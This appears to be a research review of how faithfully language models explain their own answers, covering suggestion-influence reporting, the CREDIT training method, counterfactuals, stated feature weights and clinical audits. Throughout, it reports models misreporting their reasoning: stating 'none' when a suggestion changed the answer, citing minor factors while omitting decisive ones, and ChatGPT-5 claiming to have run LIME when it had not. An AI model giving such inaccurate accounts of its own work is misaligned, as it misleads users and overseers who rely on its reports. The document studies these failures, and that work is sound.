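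For example, they asked a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. It answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs without a suggestion, but "J.R. Ewing" when the user suggested that. Its closing line reported the influence on its answer as "none", which was an omission because the suggestion had changed the answer. The same model answered that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses in all four runs without a suggestion, so it made a false attribution when it credited a user who had suggested 32.

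With only four runs for comparison, a suggestion that has no effect can look influential by chance. This happens when the model gives the suggested answer in one run but in at most one of the four others. If a model gives that answer half the time, with or without the suggestion, then after a run in which it does so, the chance of this is 5/16, or 31%. Few questions are so evenly split, though, and when Zhou and colleagues simulated new sets of four runs, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same.

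They summarize the two errors with *balanced accuracy*:

½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the user or never does. The table's two middle columns show how often each model credited the suggestion.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
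| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

In their closing lines, nine of the eleven models credited between 1% and 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of those that had made no difference, so its closing line barely indicates whether a suggestion influenced the answer. When the closing line named nothing, the models disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response in at most 3% of the checked cases where a suggestion had changed the answer.

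These omissions are less common in practice than the percentages might suggest, because frontier models seldom follow wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions influenced the answers to 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about misconceptions. But a user who sees "none" cannot tell which answers were influenced.

The wording of the instruction may explain some of the omissions. If a model evaluates a suggestion and reaches the same answer, "none" could be a reasonable response, since the prompt doesn't define "depends on" as "would have been different without". Zhou and colleagues tried a stricter instruction with this definition, but only on three open-weight models. On their main test set, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.56 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 for the larger Qwen3-14B. How frontier models would respond to the stricter wording is unknown.

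Models also credit some sources more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of influential user suggestions but 92% of influential answer keys in the system prompt, where a developer gives instructions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited the answer key, but it influenced GPT-5 in only 8 cases and GPT-5 mini in only 14.

In all these experiments the added information points to an answer, and the definition of influence relies on this. Even a suggestion that pushes the model towards some third answer counts as non-influential. The test can't be applied as it stands to a neutral detail, such as a line about chocolate, because it points to no answer. The results therefore show only how models report hints. Models could well omit the influence of neutral details more often, because a hint at least looks like a reason for the answer.

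### Training models to report influence

Zhou and colleagues also trained models to report influence more accurately, using a method they call CREDIT. A model answers questions that come with added information, and the removal test labels each piece as influential or not. Software then rewrites only the closing line of each response. If the information was influential, the software names it there and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise it writes "none". Finally, the model trains on its own corrected responses.

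Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on the main test set from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model omitted every influential suggestion and falsely credited 1% of the others with influence. After training, both error rates were 14%. On the larger set used for the frontier models, the trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.5. A control model trained on the same closing lines, shuffled among the examples, stayed at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

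A simple rule can achieve some of the gain. Attributing an answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without using a model, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer without the suggestion. A fairer test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where this rule can do no better than chance. On this test, the trained Qwen3-8B scored between 0.74 and 0.80, depending on the question set, and the untrained version scored about 0.50.

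Training a model to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning did not lead it to do so in its answer. Zhou and colleagues took the examples in which the user's suggestion influenced the answer and added a sentence to the reasoning saying so. After training, the reasoning distinguished influential from non-influential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the closing line of the answer stayed at 0.50, which is chance level.

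One possible cause was that the model had learned to repeat its original closing lines, which were kept in the training examples. In the influential examples, 59% of those lines said "none". To check, Zhou and colleagues trained another copy without using the closing lines as targets. Its reasoning scored 0.73, and its closing lines credited none of 52 influential suggestions. That rules out repetition as the cause, but the paper doesn't identify another. Perhaps the model learned to write a sentence in one place without learning to make the closing line agree with it.

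CREDIT's models often draft a closing line in their reasoning. After training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of these responses, up from 2%. In one case, the model's reasoning cited a "verified answer" tag in the question's metadata, but its final line was "none". Someone who reads only the reasoning or only the answer may get the wrong account of what influenced the model.

The trained models may also have learned which questions people tend to need help with, rather than anything about their own processing. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion ranked a random influential case above a random non-influential one 78% of the time. Adding the model's own closing line raised this to 87%, so the line carries some extra information, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model is introspecting.

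The training also doesn't improve reporting for every source of influence. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information improved reporting for all four and for two new kinds, but the score for notes in the system prompt stayed at about 0.63. A model trained to disclose hints might therefore still fail to report the influence of an irrelevant sentence, such as one about chocolate.

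Anyone who can run the model again has the simpler option of rerunning it without the suggestion. One such run reproduced the removal test's labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because the run was one of the four behind the labels. By comparison, the best trained models scored 0.90 when reporting on user suggestions in the main test set. The number of extra runs grows with the number of details to check.

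### Comparing the stated and the measured effect

The method that Matton and colleagues use works for details that don't point to an answer. It divides a question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages or the patient's vital signs, and has a second language model rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The measured effect of a concept is how far the distribution of answers shifts, averaged over the rewritten versions. For one version, with probability P(*y*) for answer *y* before the change and P′(*y*) after it, the shift is

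Σ P′(*y*) × ln [ P′(*y*) / P(*y*) ]

Suppose a model assigns a patient's profile a probability of 0.37 for HIGH and 0.63 for LOW. If removing the chocolate line lowers HIGH to 0.33, the effect is about 0.003. If removing the diagnosis lowers it to 0.10, the effect is about 0.19. The measure has no sign, so it can't show whether a model states the direction of an effect correctly.

The stated effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the stated and measured effects across all the concepts in a question. Because a correlation ignores the overall level of the effects, it can miss false attributions. If the diagnosis, sleep and chocolate have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the explanations cite them 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, the correlation is 1, even though half of the explanations give chocolate as a reason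 when it had no effect.

Matton and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on the stereotype questions and 0.50 on the medical ones, GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30. These scores are very uncertain because there were so few questions. The 90% interval for Claude's medical score runs from 0.01 to 0.59, so the ranking of the models could easily be wrong.

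One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question asks which man is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a measured effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often named the man who asked for help.

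Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model refuse when a question mentions social identity. The refusal is reasonable, but the explanation cites a concept that had little influence on the response and omits the one that mattered.

Medical explanations had the same fault. For a question about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.32), but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. These details are all clinically relevant, so a model can misreport its reasons even when nothing irrelevant is present.

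### Stated weights

Stated weights are more specific than a list of reasons, so they allow a stricter comparison. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open-weight models predict whether borrowers would repay their loans, and estimated Shapley values for 250 loans. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether a given feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

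The paper compares the models' explanations with their Shapley values for only two features, the ratio of debt to income and the loan's sub-grade, which makes six comparisons for three models. Five of the six matched, which gives little support to the abstract's claim that the explanations often fail to match the Shapley values. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which described a high debt ratio as negative although its Shapley values were positive at higher ratios. The models were also asked about a loan application in general rather than about their own predictions, so a matching explanation may only reflect common knowledge about lending.

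Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops' catalogues. Three models gave a yes-or-no answer and a weight for every field or word. The researchers then removed the fields or words with the highest weights, in steps from 10% to 90%, and measured how quickly the models' accuracy fell.

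If the weights are faithful, accuracy drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The area averaged between 0.15 and 0.32 for the models' own weights on whole fields, depending on the model and prompt, but stayed below 0.1 for weights computed by external methods. The comparison slightly favours the computed weights, since those methods also work by altering features and observing the output, but the gap appeared for all three models.

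The stated weights also depended on how the researchers asked. They used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten examples, then compared the feature rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, so two of its rankings typically put about 80% of pairs in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B were often between 0 and 0.5. A shift in stated weights after someone adds a line about chocolate may therefore be no larger than the shift from rewording the request.

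With two of the three prompts, Claude's weights were also far less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful. The other two models showed almost no such difference.

Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had arrived at the weights. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs on many altered inputs. It had actually produced the weights in a single reply without running LIME, and in some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed and said that it had not run LIME. Llama's account changed from one record to the next. A model's description of its method is also a self-report, so it needs checking as much as the weights do.

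The paper proposes a hybrid method, ELLMER, which collects the features that the models rank highest in their stated weights and applies a computed method only to those. It nearly matched the full computed methods while using between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens. This shortcut is risky for irrelevant details. If a model never lists chocolate among its top features, the method may never test it, and can then repeat the omission that a check should find.

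### Self-written counterfactuals

A user can also ask what would have to change for the model to answer differently. The reply is a counterfactual, such as "if the patient's blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted low risk". The user can easily check it by giving the model the altered case in a new session. A counterfactual is *valid* if the answer changes as stated, and *minimal* if no smaller change would have been enough. If the prediction changes to low risk once blood pressure falls to 128, a counterfactual of 110 is valid but not minimal, and one of 132 is invalid.

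Mayne and colleagues measured both properties exactly by running each model on every possible combination of feature values. They used three datasets that described people or houses by two to four features, with between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations in each. They could then see where a model's answer changed and find the smallest change in the features that would change it.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it changed far more than necessary. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave a correct but uninformative answer in 46% of cases: the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

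When asked for the smallest possible change, the models made changes that were too small. On the income dataset, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. In 30 samples of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the model evaluated candidate changes as if another system would judge them, and never considered whether its own answer would change. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on the house dataset only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

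Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at this task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, seem to contradict them. They asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own answer, and found that larger models succeeded much more often (the rank correlation between size and success was 0.87). The table shows how often the edits changed the answer with their basic prompt on the two tasks, which were judging whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another.

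| Model | Parameters | Film reviews | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| | 3 billion | 44% | 21% |
| | 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| | 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| | 3 billion | 22% | 55% |
| | 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| | 14 billion | 81% | 84% |
| | 32 billion | 92% | 95% |
| | 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Model size explains much of the disagreement, because most of the improvement occurs among small models. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate an average gain of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, but Llama gained only two points on film reviews between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is more than three doublings. The open-weight models that Mayne and colleagues tested all had at least 27 billion parameters, so their tests would have missed the sizes at which the gains are largest.

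The two studies also measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text stayed to the original, not how far it went past the point where the answer changes. Replacing "dull" with "superb" is a tiny edit, but it makes a review much more positive than it needs to be. A model can make that edit using ordinary knowledge of English, without being able to tell where its own answer would change. Scale clearly helps models write edits that change the answer, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps them find the smallest such edit.

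An explanation can look better without being more faithful. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues had models name the important words first and then edit only those. The edits overlapped more with the evidence that human annotators had marked, but they did not consistently change the answer more often, and for the largest models they usually changed it less often. The overlap score also has a flaw when irrelevant words influence the answer. If a model's verdict on a review depended on an irrelevant word, editing that word would be the right counterfactual, but the edit would count as a mistake because no annotator had marked the word as evidence.

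## An audit of psychiatric risk scores, and other clinical tests

In April 2026, Panda and colleagues gave four language models psychiatric profiles with a growing number of irrelevant details, and recorded the models' risk scores and stated weights. The audit gives fairly good evidence that some models' scores drift as details accumulate, but its abstract claims more than that. The finding that the first few details matter most could be largely an artifact, because the analysis doesn't subtract the noise floor.

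### Fifty patients, fifty details

Panda and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients with 15 baseline features each, including current diagnosis, depression score, hours of sleep and weekly alcohol intake, as well as race, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. They then added irrelevant details in random batches of five, up to 50, which gave eleven versions of each profile. These details included handedness, favourite colour and whether the patient used Spotify or Apple Music.

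Four prompts asked for a hospitalization risk score. One was neutral. The "logical" prompt asked for formal causal reasoning, the "human impact" prompt stressed personal consequences and vulnerability, and the "clinical judgment" prompt told the model to act as a clinical expert. Each model scored each version five times under each prompt:

50 patients × 11 versions × 4 prompts × 4 models × 5 runs = 44,000 runs

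Write r̄ₜ for a patient's average score over five runs with *t* batches added, and r̄₀ for the average at baseline. Instability is the distance between them:

Δₜ = |r̄ₜ − r̄₀|

If the baseline average is 40 and the average with ten added details is 43, then Δ₂ is 3. Δ₂ would also be 3 if the second average were 37, because it measures only the size of the change.

To test whether instability grows with the number of batches, the researchers fitted a linear mixed-effects model for each pairing of language model and prompt. The fitted lines have the same slope for every patient but can start at different heights, so a patient whose scores are always far from baseline doesn't distort the slope. A second version fits all four prompts together and tests whether each prompt's line is higher or steeper than the neutral prompt's.

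The paper defines the line as covering only the ten versions with added details. Instability at baseline is zero by definition, so including those zeros would tilt the line upwards even if the details had no effect.

### Results by model

The table gives the p-value for the slope in each of the 16 pairs. A low value is evidence that instability grows as details accumulate.

| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgment | Human impact | Logical |
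|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |

Ten of the 16 p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Panda and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, to correct for running eleven tests on each model. Eight p-values are below this lower threshold: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama and one for Claude. Gemini's p-value of 0.005 is just above it.

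In the abstract, however, they report a significant increase "across all models and prompts". They also describe it as an increase in predicted risk, but the measure has no sign, so it can't show whether predicted risk rose or fell.

Claude's p-value of 0.999 is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether its p-values are one-sided, like its stated hypothesis that the slope is above zero. If they are, 0.999 means that Claude's scores moved closer to the baseline as details accumulated under the logical prompt. If they are two-sided, the slope was almost exactly zero.

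Even the eight low p-values may overstate the evidence. The batches accumulate, so a detail that raises a patient's score in one version will tend to raise it in every later version. The statistical model allows each patient a different starting level but otherwise treats these deviations as independent, which makes the slopes look more certain than they are. The results table also omits the slopes, and a very small slope can have a very small p-value.

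Average instability also varied by prompt, and was highest with the logical prompt and lowest with the clinical judgment prompt. Both prompts told the model that its contributions must sum exactly, so that requirement alone can't explain the difference. Scores may simply have varied more between identical runs under the logical prompt, which would raise its whole instability line even if the added details had no effect.

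### Why the first five details seem to matter most

The first five irrelevant details produced the largest single rise in instability for every model. Panda and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to the first irrelevant information they receive, and that most real clinical records may contain enough of it to make the models unreliable.

But the first step also includes the whole noise floor. Instability is zero at baseline because the baseline average is compared with itself, while at every later step it is compared with another five-run average. By the formula given earlier, two such averages differ by about 2 points through chance alone if the standard deviation between runs is 4.

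Clinical scores can vary a lot between identical runs. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system reviewed each patient's record ten times, and its assessments were highly consistent for only 14% of 190 patients.

Taking absolute values adds a second distortion. Suppose that each detail pushes the score up or down at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. After *n* details, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2 × 4²/5 from the noise and 0.25*n* from the details, so the expected instability is

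√(2/π) × √(6.4 + 0.25*n*)

The table compares this with details that have no effect at all.

| Details added | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details have no effect | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Each detail has the same small random effect | 0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the first five details seem to add 2.2 points and the next 45 only 1.3, although no detail is more influential than any other. Even without noise, the first step would be the largest (0.9 points, against 0.4 for the second step), because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. A model with no special sensitivity to the first details should therefore show a large first step followed by a slower rise.

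The slope is less vulnerable to this problem. A constant noise floor raises every point on the line equally, so it can't produce the upward slopes for GPT-4o mini, though noise could if that model's scores became more variable as the profiles grew longer. But the slope test would miss a real jump at the first step followed by a plateau. That jump is the effect Panda and colleagues emphasize most, and the figure that seems to show it includes the noise.

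Claude's results contain a hint of a real effect at the first step, where the confidence interval for its average instability was widest. The researchers attribute that width to a few patients whose scores moved dramatically, but those patients might just have had the noisiest scores.

### What would settle it

The existing 44,000 scores are enough for a first correction. If σ₀ and σₜ are a patient's standard deviations between runs at baseline and with *t* batches added, the squared difference between the two averages is, on average,

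true shift² + σ₀²/5 + σₜ²/5

The five runs in each condition give estimates of both variances. Subtracting the last two terms leaves an unbiased estimate of the squared shift. The estimate would be very rough for one patient, and could be negative, but an average over 50 patients would show whether the first step remains after this correction.

A more direct check is to run each baseline profile five more times and treat the new runs as another version with nothing added. That takes 50 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 runs, a modest addition to the original experiment. Any instability in this version is noise. Versions with neutral filler would control for profile length.

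Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this kind of measurement for yes-or-no clinical decisions in *Instability Floors*. They gave an AI agent sixteen synthetic cases, repeated each one ten times with identical wording, and recorded six actions, such as admitting the patient or prescribing an opioid. Two runs of the same case disagreed about an action 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, an action for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a floor measured on one model is a poor estimate of another's.

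They also worked out how a real effect would appear. If a change to the prompt shifts the probability of an action by δ, the expected share of pairs that disagree is

average of the two noise floors + δ²

Suppose changing the prompt raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Two runs of the original prompt disagree 50% of the time and two runs of the changed prompt 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. A run of the original prompt and a run of the changed prompt disagree 50% of the time, so a real shift of ten percentage points adds only one point of disagreement. A rate of disagreement close to the floor is therefore weak evidence that a model is stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend also testing the direction of the changes, since noise is equally likely to cause changes in either direction. In the psychiatric audit, that would mean averaging r̄ₜ − r̄₀ over patients without taking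 the absolute value. The squared shift is also needed, because details that raise some patients' scores and lower others' would cancel in the signed average.

Young and Matthews (2026) took these precautions in a later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which were also in the psychiatric audit. They changed only the patient's stated race and sex, or a name suggesting them. They then compared each answer with the answer to the same case when the patient was a white man, using the same random seed where the model allowed it. They treated the case rather than the run as the unit of analysis and reported each configuration's noise floor.

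None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

This result is compatible with the psychiatric audit. Young and Matthews swapped one descriptor for another rather than adding as many as fifty lines, and developers train models to be careful about race but presumably not about litter or handedness. Young and Matthews also used a single prompt, and their limits on differences in opioid decisions are looser than those for pain ratings. But their result shows that a clinical audit can set a tight upper limit on an effect, which is much more useful than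 a p-value for a slope.

### The weights that models stated

The models in the psychiatric audit also listed how much each feature contributed to the score. Drinking coffee received −0.1, donating blood −0.2, being bilingual −0.5 and having a driving licence +0.5. Many of these weights were similar in size to those for age or socioeconomic status, and in some cases to the weight for the diagnosis.

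The reasons given for the weights often sounded clinical. One model's reason for the blood donation weight was "engagement in health-promoting activities", and another response listed bilingualism as a possible protective factor for "cognitive reserve". Panda and colleagues see implicit moral judgments in the weights, because behaviour that people approve of tended to lower the stated risk. They add that the weights varied in size and even in sign between patients. Some of that variation is reasonable, since patients differ in details such as whether they have a driving licence, and a few of the details may be relevant to risk in ways that aren't obvious.

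The prompts may have produced many of the weights. The logical prompt required a numerical weight for every feature, and both it and the clinical judgment prompt required the contributions to add up exactly. A model has to write 65 numbers for 65 features, and small weights such as −0.1 help it reach the right total. This isn't a full explanation, because the model could just as easily have given coffee a weight of zero. A list that sums exactly can also look like a set of Shapley values even when the model hasn't calculated any.

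Panda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check these weights against real influence. The removal test could check the larger weights, but the smallest ones would require a very large number of runs. Suppose the scores range from 0 to 100 and have a standard deviation of 4 between runs. A researcher would need 512 runs of each version for the driving licence, and 12,800 for coffee, to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the claimed effect. Where the probabilities of the possible scores are available, reading them directly would avoid most of these runs.

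### Attribution entropy

To make these lists comparable, Panda and colleagues propose a standard measure of "attribution entropy", which would capture how evenly a model spreads its weights over clinical and non-clinical features. They give no formula, but *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines a suitable one. Divide the absolute value of each weight *w* by the total to get that feature's share:

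pᵢ = |wᵢ| / Σ |wⱼ|

The entropy is then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with zero shares contributing nothing. It is zero when one feature has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when all *n* features have equal weight. That maximum rises from 2.71 for 15 features to 4.17 for 65, so adding lines can raise the entropy simply by making the list longer. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of how models read documents, normalizes entropy to keep scores comparable when the number of features varies. Dividing H by ln *n* does this and gives a value between 0 and 1.

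Even then, entropy doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. The table shows four imaginary lists of weights.

| List | Diagnosis | Sleep | Chocolate | Coffee | Normalized entropy | Share on irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 | 25% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.875 | 75% |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

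Lists A and B have the same entropy, although most of B's weight is on chocolate and coffee. List D has the lowest entropy, and its entire score is based on chocolate. The share of weight on irrelevant features separates the lists correctly.

Researchers who work with images already use a version of this share. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines relevance mass accuracy as the credit inside the relevant part of an image divided by the total credit. If credits are taken as absolute values, the share on irrelevant features is one minus this accuracy. *GECOBench* (2024) applies the measure to words and shows that it can be high even when a relevant word gets no credit. For example, if the two relevant words in a four-word sentence receive credits of 0.9 and 0, and the other two receive 0 and 0.1, the mass accuracy is 0.9.

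The share also depends on how many irrelevant features there are. Suppose a model gives each of 15 clinical features a weight of 0.5 and each irrelevant feature a weight of 0.1. The irrelevant share is 6% with five irrelevant features and 40% with fifty, even though the weight of each feature is the same. A study that adds irrelevant features in batches should therefore also report the ratio of the average weight per irrelevant feature to the average weight per clinical feature, which is 0.2 in both cases.

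A low share doesn't make a list of weights faithful, since the chocolate line may really have raised the score.

### Models compared with people

Panda and colleagues had no clinicians score their profiles, so we can't tell whether people's scores would have been more stable. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on other clinical decisions in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They prepared 800 versions of clinical texts. Some swapped or removed the patient's gender, some made the patient sound unsure or more expressive, and others turned a case description into a conversation or a summary. Four language models and 36 medical students then answered three questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic and needed further resources, such as a test.

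The researchers conclude that changes in gender and style affected models' answers more than people's. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the altered ones. People scored higher than models on almost every comparison.

Mutual information is misleading when one of the groups being compared almost always gives the same answer, and the models hardly ever recommended managing at home. Suppose a model recommends it in 2 of 100 cases and gives the same answers after rewording. Its mutual information is 0.098, the highest possible with so few such recommendations. A student who recommends it in 50 cases and then changes 20 answers, ten in each direction, scores 0.193, about twice as high, despite being less consistent. The result for gender and style may therefore partly reflect how rarely the models' answers varied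 from case to case.

For conversations and summaries, Gourabathina and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of recommendations that changed. By this measure, people's recommendations changed about 20% more than models' did. But no student saw two versions of the same case, so some of these changes are disagreements between different students, who agreed only modestly even on unaltered texts. GPT-4 wrote the conversations and summaries and may also have left out clinical information, in which case a changed recommendation could be right.

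The comparison is still a good reason not to treat human judgment as perfectly stable. But it doesn't show how people respond to irrelevant details, because the study changed the wording and format of cases instead of adding facts. The dilution experiments are still the closest human evidence on that question.

### Irrelevant sentences and old reports

The effect of irrelevant clinical text depends heavily on how researchers choose it. Hong and colleagues built a set of medical questions with one distracting sentence in each, and the accuracy of nine open-weight models fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. The same models lost only 7 to 13 points on an older set of distractors. Medical training gave little protection, since MedGemma 27B, a model adapted for medicine, fell from 73.3% to 51.9% on the harder set. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of Hong and colleagues'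 questions, and neither found a distracting sentence that changed the correct answer. The psychiatric audit reports no such check.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested models on inputs closer to a real patient record. They asked models that read both images and text whether a chest X-ray was abnormal, and placed up to five older reports before the current image and its report. The older reports covered a brain scan, an abdominal scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray.

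| Model | Accuracy with no older reports | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The older reports barely affected the two strongest models. Depending on the number of reports, GPT-5 changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro changed about 1%. Some of GPT-5's changes may be random variation, because it ran at its default temperature and the researchers didn't measure how often its answers change when the prompt stays the same. These figures don't fit the paper's statement that models "treat all provided text as equally informative".

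The test was also harsher than one that added only irrelevant information. Restrepo and colleagues always gave the older reports the opposite finding to the current X-ray, normal if it was abnormal and abnormal if it was normal. A knee report is irrelevant either way, but an earlier chest X-ray of the same patient is evidence that a radiologist would want to see. That report alone could explain some of the weaker models' losses.

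GPT-5's steadiness may be weak evidence of how well it reads X-rays. In a separate experiment, it was right 83% of the time whether it was given both the X-ray and the current report or the report alone. Replacing the X-ray with one that had the opposite finding lowered its accuracy only to 82%, measured against the original diagnosis. A model that takes its answer from the current report can be unaffected by an old knee scan while hardly using the X-ray.

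## What stability shows about trustworthiness

If a model's answer and explanation stay the same when someone adds irrelevant details, that is good evidence that similar details won't change them. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is right or the explanation is faithful. For example, a model that gives every patient the same score for the same reason is perfectly stable, but doctors shouldn't rely on it because it ignores the differences between patients.

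### Why instability is a reason for distrust

Two patients who differ only in whether they like chocolate should get the same risk score. If they don't, one may be sent to hospital and the other home for no good reason. Unstable explanations can also mislead. A doctor who reads that short sleep contributed most to the score may treat the sleep first, but that plan is hard to defend if the explanation would have ranked the diagnosis first without the line about chocolate.

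Instability also makes models easier to manipulate. If mentioning a hobby lowers a loan applicant's predicted risk of default, applicants can add hobbies to their forms without becoming more likely to repay.

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) show mathematically that if an explanation changes much more than the model's output does between similar inputs, it must misdescribe the model for at least some of those inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should also help researchers find faithful ones. That may be true where noise is the main problem, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

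Some researchers ask for too much stability. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model by the average similarity of its Shapley values across all pairs of texts with the same label. But two patients may both be labelled high-risk, one because of a recent admission and the other because of heavy drinking. A model that gave the same explanation for both would score well but be wrong about at least one of them.

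### Trust and warranted trust

People can trust a model that isn't trustworthy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as accepting a risk in the belief that the model will behave in a particular way the user expects, which the paper calls a "contract". The model is trustworthy for that contract if it can behave that way. The trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model less trustworthy would also lower the trust.

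They give the example of a user who trusts a model's predictions because its interface looks good. If the predictions got worse, the interface and the user's trust would stay the same, so the trust is unwarranted even if the predictions happen to be accurate. A stable explanation can also produce unwarranted trust. If a hospital's software always displays "main factor: diagnosis", doctors may find it reassuring, and would find it just as reassuring if the model got worse.

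Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether people's trust in a model is warranted by measuring that trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring the trust again. A larger change means that more of the original trust was warranted.

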